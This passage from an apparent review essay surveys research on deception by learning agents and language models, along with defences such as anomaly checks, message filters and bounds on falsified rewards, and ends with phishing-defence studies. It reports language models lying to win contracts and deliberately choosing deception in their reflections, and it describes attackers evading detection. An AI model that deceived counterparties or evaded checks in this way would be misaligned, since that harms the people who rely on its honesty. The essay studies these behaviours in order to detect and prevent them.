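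They also relate their findings to interpersonal deception theory by using a model's size as a measure of cognitive load. Larger critics were harder to deceive, and larger lobbyists gained more from feedback. But in the theory, load is the strain a task puts on the deceiver. A larger model presumably has more capacity to cope with a given task, so greater size should indicate lower load.

### Competing for customers and votes

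Language models can also become more deceptive through competition, without a bonus for deception or an instruction to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. In sales, a 6.3% increase in purchases came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

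The models became more deceptive even though the researchers had told them to remain truthful. An audience that cannot check a claim will reward a convincing falsehood as readily as a convincing truth, so training for approval can favour both. The percentages are increases relative to the starting level, so a large increase may start from a small base. They measure what the models wrote, not whether the models had any representation that it was false.

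In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Two bidders each had a private profile of their real abilities, costs and limitations. A client chose between them based on what they said, and an auditor that could see the profiles counted their false claims. The bidders came from six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o acted as both client and auditor.

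After a session, each bidder reflected on it in writing and revised its own instructions. As in the lobbying experiment, the models' weights stayed the same. When the researchers neither allowed nor forbade deception, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before reflection and 90–98% after a single round of it. The share of turns that contained deception rose more clearly, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 40% to 60% for DeepSeek. The bidders' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

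Deception may not have caused the wins, because reflection may have made the bidders more persuasive in other ways. When Ying and colleagues asked models to reflect on how to win honestly, Gemini won every contract, but it still made false claims. Gemini and another model, Kimi, made over five false claims per session after this guidance, compared with about 3.7 after neutral reflection, although in a smaller share of their turns. Strategies from reflection that encouraged deception also transferred better to new scenarios. With these strategies, Gemini and Qwen won all of their contracts in nine unfamiliar scenarios, whereas Qwen won 67% with an honest one.

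The experiment by Ying and colleagues shows that a little experience of competition can make an already deceptive model more deceptive. They also describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals cannot displace once it is common. Their experiment cannot show this, because each model revised its instructions only once.

The study also offers the most direct evidence about intentions. After neutral guidance, Gemini's written reflections explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen's in 60%. When asked to assess their own statements, the models recognised every falsehood that the auditor had found. Each bidder could consult its true profile, so these false claims look more like deliberate deception than error. After guidance that encouraged deception, however, Gemini recognised only 67% of its falsehoods and Qwen 70%. The researchers interpret this as a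 form of self-deception, but a model's report about itself may not match the process that produced its bid. The models may have come to believe their claims, or merely stopped admitting that they were false.

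## How can a learning agent detect or withstand deception?

The teammates in Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task recovered from false messages through further training. Someone facing a single scam has no chance to retrain and try again, so a defence has to expose the deception while it is happening or limit the damage. Defences differ in how much information about the deceiver they require beforehand, and in whether researchers have tested them against a deceiver that knows about the defence and adapts to it, as the attackers in the inspection example did.

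### Thinking one step further than the deceiver

An agent can try to detect deception by working out what it would do in the deceiver's place. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a simulated buyer and seller. The buyer first picks an apple or an orange, which lie at different distances, and eats it. The seller watches, then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer has to buy one of them. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values, so it has to infer from the first pick how much it can charge.

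The buyers and sellers differ in how many levels of each other's reasoning they model. A naive buyer takes whichever fruit is worth more after subtracting the distance. A trusting seller assumes that it faces this buyer and uses Bayes' rule to infer the values. A strategic buyer simulates the trusting seller and chooses its first fruit partly to influence prices. A sceptical seller expects a strategic buyer, and the most sophisticated buyer plans its choices expecting a sceptical seller. All of them maximise their own payoff and get no separate reward for deception or suspicion.

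A simplified version, without the random noise in the original choices, shows how a buyer gains from deception. Suppose a buyer values apples at 8 and oranges at 2, and the apple is 7 steps away and the orange 3. A naive buyer takes the apple, for a payoff of 8 − 7 = 1. At these distances, a naive buyer takes the apple only if it is worth more than 7 to them, so the seller charges 7 for the next one. The buyer gains another 1, for a total of 2. A strategic buyer takes the orange first, for a payoff of 2 − 3 = −1. The seller concludes that this buyer values apples at less than 7. If the seller considered all values equally likely at the start, it now maximises its expected revenue by charging 4.25 for an apple. The buyer gains 3.75 on the apple, for a total of 2.75.

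A sceptical seller can calculate which buyers would do this. In the example, they are the ones who value apples at between 7 and about 8.4. The seller therefore learns less from an orange pick than before, and raises the apple price to about 4.6. The strategic buyer still ends with 2.4, more than an honest buyer earned from a trusting seller. The seller can't recover the lost information by being sceptical, because buyers with different preferences now make the same choice. Alon and colleagues measure this loss as a fall in mutual information, which is how much the buyer's pick reveals about its preferences. In the simplified example, it drops from 0.88 bits to 0.64. In their own simulations, strategic buyers also revealed less, and suspicious sellers either reinterpreted the buyers' picks or ignored them.

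Scepticism can hurt an agent when the other side is honest. If the buyer in the example is naive, the sceptical seller still takes an apple pick as a sign that apples are worth more than 8.4 to the buyer, and charges 8.4. Nearly half of the naive buyers who picked the apple then buy the cheap orange, and the seller's average revenue from this group falls from 7 to about 5.3. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports a similar loss in simulations where overly cautious agents wrongly came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them. It proposes that paranoia may come from applying too much strategic reasoning to genuine behaviour, rather than from a deficit in theory of mind.

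Out-thinking a deceiver depends on guessing correctly how deeply the deceiver reasons. Each agent in the 2023 model can model only the agent one level below it, so it misreads all the others. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average, but an average is little help against an attacker whose depth the defender doesn't know.

### Noticing behaviour that no model explains

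An agent that can't work out what a deceiver is doing may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a parasite that looks like an ant and enters a colony to steal food. Its appearance may fool the guards, but feasting when it should be working ought to alert the colony.

The main test was a 12-round ultimatum game. In every round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver knows of two kinds of sender. A random sender offers any share with equal probability. A threshold sender starts close to zero and offers more after each refusal, up to a limit. The receiver does best to refuse a threshold sender's low offers and accept everything from a random sender, because refusals don't change a random sender's offers.

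A deceiver that can simulate the receiver exploits this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver cannot detect the deception with Bayes' rule, because a random sender is as likely to make five tiny offers in a row as any other particular sequence of five. Deceivers kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, and the receiver never changed its behaviour.

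The mechanism that Alon and colleagues added works as follows in each round:

1. The agent simulates many games against every type of opponent it knows about, given what has happened so far.
2. It checks whether the opponent's moves look typical of each type. If a type's moves don't depend on earlier rounds, the agent compares how often each move occurred with how often that type would make it. Otherwise it compresses the sequence of moves with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and compares the result with compressed sequences from the simulations. A deceiver that keeps repeating one low offer produces a sequence that compresses unusually well.
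3. It checks whether its own total reward lies within the range that the simulations predict for that type.
4. It rules out any type that fails either check, for the rest of the game.
5. When no type is left, it stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a protective policy. In a zero-sum game, it plays whatever has the best worst case. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer.

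Refusing everything also hurts the receiver, but it works as a threat. Alon and colleagues let the deceiver know exactly how the mechanism works, so it could predict when the receiver would stop cooperating. The deceiver still posed as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total within the expected range. At one pair of settings, the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. A greedier deceiver that aimed to keep at least half of the money took part only when the settings were lax.

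The mechanism makes the disguise harder to maintain, because the deceiver has to behave more like whatever it is imitating, but it does not reveal what the deceiver is after. The operators of a fake trading platform would face the same problem if their targets insisted on regular withdrawals.

The other test was a zero-sum game in which the players see each other's moves but learn their payoffs only at the end. One of two payoff tables applies. The row player may know which, and the column player tries to infer it from the row player's moves. An informed row player can start with the row that suits the other table, leading the column player to choose a column that looks safe and lose 4. A column player that reasons one level deeper detects this deception and wins 2 per round. The row player can't model such an opponent and attributes the strange moves to chance.

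Alon and colleagues gave this deceptive row player the anomaly check. It detected that the column player, a better deceiver, was making atypical moves, and it switched to the row with the best worst-case payoff, which happens to be the honest one. This protected it from the column player's deception, and both players scored 0.

### How the same check produces unfounded suspicion

When the sender really was random, strict settings led the receiver to refuse a harmless partner's offers and lose money. This happens easily under the rule for rewards, which requires the receiver's total to lie between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. A higher ω makes the rule stricter. At ω = 0.3, the allowed range is the middle 40%, so a random sender would fail more than half the time in the first round alone, and one failure rules it out for good. But the same setting reduced the deceivers'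 advantage by more than 40%.

Designers can reduce false alarms by testing the settings on simulated opponents of the known types. They can't reduce missed deceptions this way because they lack a model of the deceiver. Alon and colleagues also found that the best settings against one deceiver were not the best against the other or against a random sender.

Alon and colleagues suggest that the same process may contribute to paranoia in people. Someone with a mistaken idea of how honest people behave will find ordinary behaviour atypical and may conclude that a cunning opponent is behind it. Unlike the sceptical seller, this person doesn't need a theory of the other side's strategy. A company's fraud detector could make the same mistake about a new foreign supplier whose invoices differ from those it has processed before. Alon and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree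 of fit, so that a small mismatch leads to a milder response than permanent refusal.

The reward check also responds to unexpectedly large rewards. Alon and colleagues note that designers could turn off this response, since such rewards benefit the agent. That would be unwise for an agent that handles investments, because the scams that the FBI describes begin with surprisingly large profits.

### Filtering messages

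Agents that exchange messages at every step need to judge individual messages, or the teammates who send them, more quickly. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to alter one team member's messages so as to reduce the team's reward, with a penalty for altering them too much. The attacker did not change the member's actions, to avoid suspicion.

Their defence is a filter with two parts. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a reconstructor replaces the suspect ones with its best guess at the original. The filter performed poorly when the researchers disabled either part. To train it, they needed to know which messages the attacker had altered and what those messages had said before, information that is available in a simulation but seldom to real victims.

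The filter worked well against the attacker it had trained on. In a game where predators must cooperate to catch prey, the attack lowered the team's score by 40% in one version and 33% in another, and the filter restored it nearly to its original level. In an easy traffic task, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and rose to 96.4% with the filter. In a harder traffic task, it fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and rose to 93.2%, but the last two figures have margins of error of seven or eight points.

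Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker learn again. Much of the damage returned, with the predators' scores falling by about 30% and 20%.

To prepare for attackers that adapt, Xue and colleagues modelled the attacker and the filter as players in a zero-sum game. They kept collections of attackers and filters, and measured how each attacker fared against each filter. From these results they computed an equilibrium, in which each side picks from its collection at random with certain probabilities. They then trained a new attacker to do as well as possible against the mix of filters, and a new filter to do the same against the mix of attackers. They added both to the collections and repeated these steps. If this continues until training no longer produces a better attacker or filter, the two mixes form an equilibrium of the whole game.

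The table compares the average team reward with this training and with a single filter. Higher numbers are better, including the negative ones.

| Task | Single filter | Mix of filters |
|---|---|---|
| Predators, no penalty for a failed catch | 40.74 | 41.75 |
| Predators, with a penalty | 31.91 | 35.38 |
| Traffic, easy | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| Traffic, hard | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| StarCraft II, first battle | 11.32 | 12.36 |
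| StarCraft II, second battle | 16.33 | 17.70 |

The mix did better every time, by 2% to 11%. It also did better in two more battles where two of the four team members were malicious, although the researchers assumed these attackers could not coordinate. A zero-sum model suits this problem because the attacker's only aim is to hurt the team. It would suit a bank's customer line less well, for the reasons that apply to Yang and Yu's game.

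Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, judge senders by whether their actions fit their words. They used the coverage task of Blumenkamp and Prorok, but had the agents send what they observed in a form that others can interpret. Each agent asks what it would have done if it had seen what its teammate reports. It then compares the value of that action with the value of what the teammate actually did:

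ρ = V(reported situation, my action) − V(reported situation, teammate's action)

A teammate's action counts as inconsistent if ρ exceeds a threshold. For example, a teammate would fail this test if it reported that the whole eastern side was already covered and then headed east. Each agent starts with full trust in the others. After each step, it raises or lowers its trust in a teammate by an amount that depends on that teammate's record. It uses this trust as the probability of accepting the teammate's messages.

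The consistency check needs no training of its own, which turned out to be an advantage. Piazza and Behzadan compared it with a filter that had learned the statistical patterns of normal messages. The two did about equally well at first. But after the cooperative agents trained further, their messages changed, and the filter began to reject honest ones. The consistency check worked as well as before because it tests whether an agent's actions make sense.

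Agents using the check still distrusted honest agents more often than they trusted the self-interested one. This may be partly because each of the three cooperative agents had two honest teammates to misjudge and only one dishonest one. The check also requires three things that an email recipient lacks: agents must share the same policy or have access to each other's, they must be able to observe each other's actions, and a trusted third party must verify their positions.

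The self-interested agent in this experiment did not learn to evade the check, though it probably could have by choosing lies that fit its own plans. For example, an agent that wants to go east can report that the west is covered, and its behaviour will then look sensible. The fake recruiters in the Binance case similarly conducted what looked like a normal series of interviews. Alon and colleagues point to later work by Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, which found that deceivers do well against theory-of-mind defences when they can exploit static play, learning biases or irrationality.

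Piazza's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, places such defences in a wider framework for describing, detecting and mitigating deception. The framework covers both learning agents and agents that follow fixed rules. It separates deceptive behaviour that emerges from misaligned objectives or an incomplete view of the situation from the intentional manipulation of outcomes. This distinction is useful to a defender because better objectives or more information might fix the first problem but would not stop intentional manipulation.

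### Limiting what false feedback can teach

Some deceivers corrupt the feedback an agent learns from, as a scam trading platform does when it shows fake profits. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, calculated how much false feedback a Q-learner can withstand before it adopts the policy an attacker wants. Their learner minimises costs, which is the same as maximising rewards with the signs reversed. Because the attacker always reports the same false cost for the same action in the same state, the attack is hard to detect and learning converges as usual, but to the wrong values.

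Suppose that the attacker changes each cost by at most e. With a discount factor γ, the resulting change in any long-run total is at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which adds up to e / (1 − γ). Writing c and Q for the true costs and the values learned from them, and c̃ and Q̃ for the falsified versions, this gives

‖Q̃ − Q‖ ≤ ‖c̃ − c‖ / (1 − γ)

where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any single entry. To impose its policy, the attacker has to shift the learned values by at least some distance D, at which point its preferred actions start to look cheapest. It therefore cannot succeed if it changes every cost by less than (1 − γ)D. Huang and Zhu call the set of such falsified costs the robust region.

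Their example is a learner that controls a valve in a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels. It learns from the true costs to open the valve when the reservoir is full. The attacker wants the valve shut at that level, so that the reservoir overflows. The long-run cost is −26.61 (a benefit) for opening the valve and 8.71 for shutting it. The smallest change that closes this gap of 35.32 is to raise the first value and lower the second by 17.66 each. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the attack cannot succeed unless it changes some cost by at least 0.2 × 17.66 = 3.53. The true costs range from −10 to 30.

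For this reservoir, the guaranteed bound underestimates the learner's resistance by a factor of at least five, which is safer for a designer than overestimating it. Solving the equations shows that an attacker able to falsify all the costs would have to change them by about 17.7, while one able to falsify only the cost of shutting the valve at the full level would have to change it by about 35.3.

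The bound holds even if the attacker knows about it, as long as the false costs stay consistent and within the limit. But to calculate it, the designer needs the true costs and has to guess which policy the attacker prefers. The bound also does not protect against an attacker whose false costs have no limit. Huang and Zhu show that such an attacker can teach the learner any policy. In the reservoir, falsifying only the costs at the full level is enough to make the learner keep the valve shut when the water is high and open when it is low.

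A scam trading platform has no such limit, so the target has to set one. For example, an investment agent could count a profit only once the money has reached an account it controls. Every false signal would then cost the scammer money.

### Planning around what others can falsify

An agent can also account for deception before it acts by considering which facts the other side can misrepresent. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, by Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, describes a way to do this with causal models. Their example is the party game Mafia, in which a hidden minority eliminates the other players one by one. Claiming to be the detective doesn't make a player the detective, but an agent that has only learned that confident claimants are often detectives may believe the claim. An agent with a causal model would consider which roles have a reason to make the claim, including the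 mafia and an innocent player who wants to shield the real detective. An agent can analyse a phishing message that announces an emergency in the same way, since announcing an emergency doesn't cause one.

The model is a network of variables linked by cause and effect. It lists what each agent wants and which variables that agent can investigate, change or misrepresent. If one agent misrepresents a variable, any other agent that later investigates it sees the false value. The planning method, Adversarial Causal Expectimax Search, builds a tree of possible moves by each side in turn. It keeps a separate record of what each agent has seen and weighs uncertain results by their probability. At the end of each branch, it scores the outcome by the planner's own payoff, by how badly the opponents did or by the difference between the two. The planner picks the move with the best expected score.

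The method's main advantage for a defender is that it can compare checks before making any of them. With a correct model, the planner could calculate that calling a bank's published number is more useful than questioning a caller who controls the answers.

Getting a correct model is the hard part, because the designer has to know each agent's goals and what it can falsify. The method also assumes that opponents maximise their own payoffs. The tree grows exponentially, so looking six turns ahead with ten options per turn means a million branches. Fritzen and colleagues suggest searching to a limited depth, or using the method only for broad choices such as whether to bluff. They provide definitions and a procedure but did not run an experiment.

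### What a defence has to know

The defences can be compared by what they require and by how their designers tested them.

| Defence | What it must know | Adaptive deceiver? |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper reasoning (Alon and colleagues, 2023) | The deceiver's payoffs and depth of reasoning | Yes, a buyer that plans around the sceptical seller |
| Anomaly check (Alon and colleagues, 2024) | How every kind of honest opponent behaves | Yes, one that knows the check |
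| Learned filter (Xue and colleagues) | Examples of altered messages and their originals | Yes; a single filter lost much of its benefit |
| Consistency check (Piazza and Behzadan) | What an honest teammate would do, and where it is | No |
| Bound on false costs (Huang and Zhu) | True costs, the attacker's preferred policy and its limits | Yes, by proof, if false costs stay consistent |
| Causal planning (Fritzen and colleagues) | What others want and can falsify | No experiment |

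Social engineers hide their goals and methods, which makes it harder to use any defence that needs a model of the attacker. The anomaly check and the consistency check need a model of honest behaviour instead. An employer or a bank has plenty of data to build one, though honest people vary far more than random senders or identical teammates do. None of these defences has been tested on a conversation in ordinary language. The experiments used prices, offers, grid moves and strings of numbers, where "typical" and "consistent" have exact meanings.

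### Training the sender to be honest

When the possible deceiver is a program, its developers can try to make it honest, so that its targets would not need to detect deception. Ward and colleagues planned to build on path-specific objectives, a method by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt. The method gives an agent no credit for benefits that reach it by a particular causal route. In this case, that route runs through the target's decision.

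Their war game shows what this would do. A weak signaller defends to persuade the target not to attack. Suppose that training evaluates the signaller's options as though the target would never attack. Every option is then credited with the 2 points for avoiding an attack, so the options differ only in the 1 point for doing what suits the signaller's type. A weak signaller now retreats and a strong one defends, so the target can tell them apart and is right every time instead of nine times in ten. The target attacks the weak signaller, whose payoff drops from 2 to 1. Averaged over both types, honesty lowers the signaller's payoff from 2.9 to 2.8.

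The method requires a causal model in which the designer can identify the forbidden route. This is easy in a game with two decisions but harder in a conversation, where a good teacher and a swindler both work by influencing what the listener thinks.

Training could instead reward honesty directly, judging it over a whole conversation because a series of true statements can still mislead. After each message, a trainer could measure whether the listener's beliefs had moved closer to the truth and reward the speaker accordingly. However, if the trainer measures only one belief, the speaker may learn to lie about everything else to support it, like the crewmates in the experiment by Sarkar and colleagues who invented evidence against the real imposter. Checking the speaker's statements as well as the listener's conclusion would prevent this, at least where someone knows the facts.

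Language models released in 2026 still misled others when they had something to gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) examined five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as they bargained over a sale in which one side had private information. On its honesty scale, an outright lie scores 0 and the neutral midpoint is 2. When only one side was informed, that side's average scores were between 1.01 and 1.26. The models seldom lied outright, but they regularly made misleading claims or withheld information that would have helped the other side. A training reward that penalised only false statements would not have discouraged most of this behaviour.

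Honesty training works only on programs whose developers want it, so it can't make a scammer's own software honest. It matters more for the defending agents that Yang and Yu proposed. Those agents would need to be honest with the people they protect, even if their designers let them mislead the strangers they talk to.

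## What have learning systems built against social engineering shown?

Five years after Yang and Yu's proposal, Rundong Yang, Zheng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other in a simulated phishing attack (*Social Engineering Attack-Defense Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They built the kind of stochastic game that Yang and Yu had outlined and specified its states, actions and rewards. Their group is separate from Grace Hui Yang's, and their model does not use interpersonal deception theory.

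### A defender trained on five stages of phishing

The game has five states: the attacker has not yet acted, has gathered information about the target, has sent the attack, has gained the target's trust, or has got the target to act. The attacker has eight actions, based on a public catalogue of attack methods, including posing as someone else and manipulating the target's behaviour. The defender also has eight actions, none of which involves sending the attacker a message. It can check how much personal information is exposed, keep an audit log or require multifactor authentication. The other five actions are, or include, cybersecurity training, and three of those have identical descriptions.

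Each stage of the attack has a vulnerability score:

score = w · log₂(1 + IL · CL / TA)

IL is the stage's importance to the attack, CL is how closely it connects to other stages, and TA is how well the target's knowledge, personality and technology protect the target at that stage. An administrator rates each from 1 to 3. The constant w depends on the number of actions and states. For the stage of researching the target, IL, CL and TA are 2, 1 and 2, so the score is w · log₂(1 + 1) = w. For building trust, they are 2, 3 and 3, so the score is w · log₂(1 + 2) ≈ 1.585w. The two remaining stages also score 1.585w, so this measure of human vulnerability only separates the research stage from the later ones. The experiment uses a single set of ratings, so it doesn't show how the defence should change for a more gullible person.

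The attacker's reward is this score multiplied by a combination of times: the recovery time weighted by the attack's probability of success, plus the time the defender spends, minus the time the attacker spends. For example, an attack on the trust-building stage might have a 30% chance of success and take 20 hours to recover from, with the defender spending 2 hours and the attacker 3. With w = 1, the score is 1.585, so the attacker's reward is 1.585 × (0.3 × 20 + 2 − 3) ≈ 7.9. The game is zero-sum, so the defender's reward is −7.9.

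Both sides learn by a form of minimax-Q, with a value for every pair of an attack a and a defence d:

Q(s, a, d) ← Q(s, a, d) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a, d) ]

Here r is the attacker's reward and V(s′) is the next state's value to the attacker under minimax play. Because the players can randomise, they can settle on strategies in cases where the naive Q-learners in Yang and Yu's example would cycle. The rewards levelled off after about 2,300 iterations.

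| State | Attacker's average reward | Defender's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | 8.32 | 0.55, 0.24, 0.21 |
| Attacker has information | 7.14 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Attack sent | 12.23 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 |
| Trust gained | 9.18 | 0.46, 0.54 |
| Target acts | 20 | 0.81, 0.19 |

In two of the five states, the defender chooses almost evenly among three actions, and in a third it chooses almost evenly between two. An even mix can be right, as in matching pennies. But it would also be expected if the actions had similar effects, and several of them are the same training under different numbers. The table of policies doesn't show which action each probability belongs to, so a company could not put the policies into practice.

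Rundong Yang and colleagues' main result is that their defender learned faster when several learning processes ran in parallel, all updating the same table of values. At the best setting, learning took 14,000 steps, 9% fewer than ordinary Q-learning (15,400) and about 20% fewer than a deep Q-network (17,400). Adding processes helped only up to a point, and with 30 of them decisions took longer again. Once trained, a defender only has to look up its policy, so slow training doesn't delay its response to an attack. The argument for speed is that attacks happen in real time, which would matter if the defender had to relearn during one, but the experiment didn't test that.

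The parallel learner also earned the defender more reward than the other two algorithms. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the defender the same expected reward, so the three algorithms would have tied if they had all reached one. The difference suggests that the other two hadn't finished learning or had faced different attackers. The experiment used a set of ratings as the target, and nobody received a phishing message. The results show that minimax learning can converge in a small model of phishing, but not that the resulting policy would protect anyone.

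### How much awareness training helps

A defender that mostly recommends training can only be as effective as that training. In 2018, Yang and Yu wanted to move away from training because it relies on the user to make the right decision every time. Field trials since then have largely supported their view, at least for the training that companies commonly buy.

The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees, whom the organisation had randomly divided into five groups of about 3,950. In four of the groups, employees who clicked on a link in one of these emails landed on a training page, which was either static or interactive and either generic or adapted to that email.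 Those in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

The training groups clicked less often than the control group, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. This difference was statistically significant but very small compared with the effect of the email itself. A message about recipients' Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8% of them, while one about a change to the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. For the vacation email, the click rate was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the training groups. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

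A reduction of this size does little against an attacker who needs only one person to click. Suppose 10% of untrained employees and 8.3% of trained ones click on a given email, independently of each other. An attacker who emails 20 people then has an 88% chance of at least one click if they are untrained and an 82% chance if they are trained.

Ho and colleagues also looked at the annual security course that every employee had to take. People who had completed it in the past month were about as likely to click as people who were overdue. This comparison wasn't randomised, unlike the one between training pages, but it controlled for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures.

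One likely reason for the weak results is that people barely looked at the training pages. More than half of the visits ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than others in the interactive groups, whereas each additional static session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds. People choose whether to finish, and only people who keep clicking can finish several sessions, so neither figure reliably measures the training's effect. Still, Ho and colleagues point out that if finishers were just more careful people, those who finished static training should also have done better, and they didn't.

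A second large trial, reported in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), found that training had no significant effect on how many people clicked a simulated phishing email (p = 0.450) or reported it (p = 0.417). The researchers assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to a lecture with a quiz, the same lecture with interactive exercises, or no training before the test, then sent each person one email. Click rates were 7% for emails that security staff had rated easy to spot and 15% for those rated hard.

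That result is weaker than the title suggests, because the firm had to train nearly everyone for legal reasons and the untrained group had only 462 members. At a click rate of about 10%, chance could move that group's figure by nearly three points either way, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of 1.7 points, like the one in San Diego. Small groups can also make a benefit look larger than it is. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster on what appears to be an earlier stage of the same project, covered about 4,000 employees and stated that interactive training had increased reporting by 37%.

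Other trials disagree about whether training helps slightly or not at all. In a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees that Ho and colleagues review, people who received training pages later clicked more often than those who did not. A follow-up by the trial's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), tried to separate the effects of what people learn from the training, the reminder that phishing exists and the fear of consequences. It found small improvements, but trained employees did no better than employees who had only received an email warning them about future failures. If most of the benefit comes from the reminder, software could deliver it just as well.

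Other evidence suggests that training may help. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a programme that sent employees a simulated phishing email every month in 2024 and gave mandatory training to those who fell for one. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025), apparently on the same programme, reports that attacks succeeded more often when new staff joined, and that newcomers made a large share of the mistakes until they had finished their training modules. The modules may have helped, or the newcomers may have needed a few weeks to learn what ordinary company email looks like. Ho and colleagues also stress that when programmes compare employees with their own earlier results, click rates can fall simply because the later emails are easier to spot.

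Training that works on attention may do better than training that teaches rules. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 field experiment with 355 students, faculty and staff at a university. Ten days after training, people who had received mindfulness training were less likely to fall for a phishing email than people who had received rule-based training or none. Ten days is a short time, though, and Ho and colleagues review other research in which gains on security quizzes disappeared within months. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* also describes a model that predicts when an employee is likely to fall for a phishing website and uses the prediction to guide warnings. A defending agent could do something similar, since it would be present when the risky message arrived.

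People who can't be trained out of clicking can still help defend each other. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email template and group, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. The hand-written rule in Yang and Yu's paper compares messages across many inboxes, and a similar system could use one employee's report to remove the email from everyone else's inbox.

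### Detectors that choose what to look at

The other way to take the burden off users is to detect attacks automatically, and some researchers have used several learning agents for this. In *A method for synthesising system architecture for IT infrastructure* (2025), Lysenko, Bokhonko and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent decides whether to consult an agent that examines emails or one that examines web pages. The consulted agent picks an indicator to look up, such as a suspicious domain or a phrase that pressures the reader, and records it as present, absent or still unknown. The coordinator then asks for more evidence or gives a verdict.

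The agents earn a reward for correct results and lose some of it for repeating a lookup. They also earn a bonus for reducing their uncertainty, equal to the fall in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) as a fraction of the starting entropy. With two possibilities, attack or honest, moving from 50% to 90% confidence lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 and earns a bonus of 0.53. The bonus encourages the agents to look up the most informative items first.

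The bonus has a drawback against a patient deceiver. If a friendly message has made the system 90% sure that the sender is honest, a clue that lowers this to 50% raises the entropy, so finding it earns no bonus. The agents would still learn from the reward for a correct verdict, but the bonus favours evidence that confirms a first impression over evidence that weakens it.

Lysenko and colleagues trained and tested the system on 48,000 emails and 32,000 web pages, half of them malicious. The table uses three measures of accuracy. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest item. F1 combines the share of attacks a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The false-positive rate is the share of honest items the system flags when its threshold is set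 to catch 95% of attacks.

| System | AUC | F1 | False-positive rate | Lookups per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.78 | 0.65 | 42% | – |
| Best detector using one kind of evidence | 0.90 | 0.84 | 18% | – |
| Single learning agent | 0.92 | 0.86 | 15% | 6.1 |
| Separate detectors combined | 0.93 | 0.88 | 13% | – |
| Coordinated agents | 0.96 | 0.92 | 8% | 3.2 |

The coordinated agents were the most accurate, and removing only the hierarchy raised the false-positive rate from 8% to 12%. The saving in lookups is harder to interpret because the single agent averaged 6.1 actions per item, which exceeds the paper's own limit of five. Some of the 15 attack types in the data are also far from their usual form. For example, tailgating, which means following someone through a secure door, appears only as a written description in an email or on a web page.

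### What an 8% false-positive rate means in an inbox

Half of the items in that test were attacks, which is far from true of most people's mail. The share of alarms that are real depends on the detection rate d, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b, the share of all messages that are attacks:

share of alarms that are real = d·b / (d·b + f(1 − b))

If 1% of 10,000 messages are attacks, the system catches 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 792 of the 9,900 honest messages. Only 95 of the 887 messages it flags, or about 11%, are attacks.

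| Share of messages that are attacks | Attacks flagged per 10,000 messages | Honest messages flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 400 | 92% |
| 10% | 950 | 720 | 57% |
| 1% | 95 | 792 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 799 | 1% |

The F1 score also falls as the base rate falls. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector would score about 0.19 instead of 0.92. For half of its alarms to be real at that base rate, its false-positive rate would have to drop from 8% to just under 1%. The Park–Levine model describes the same dependence on the base rate for human judges.

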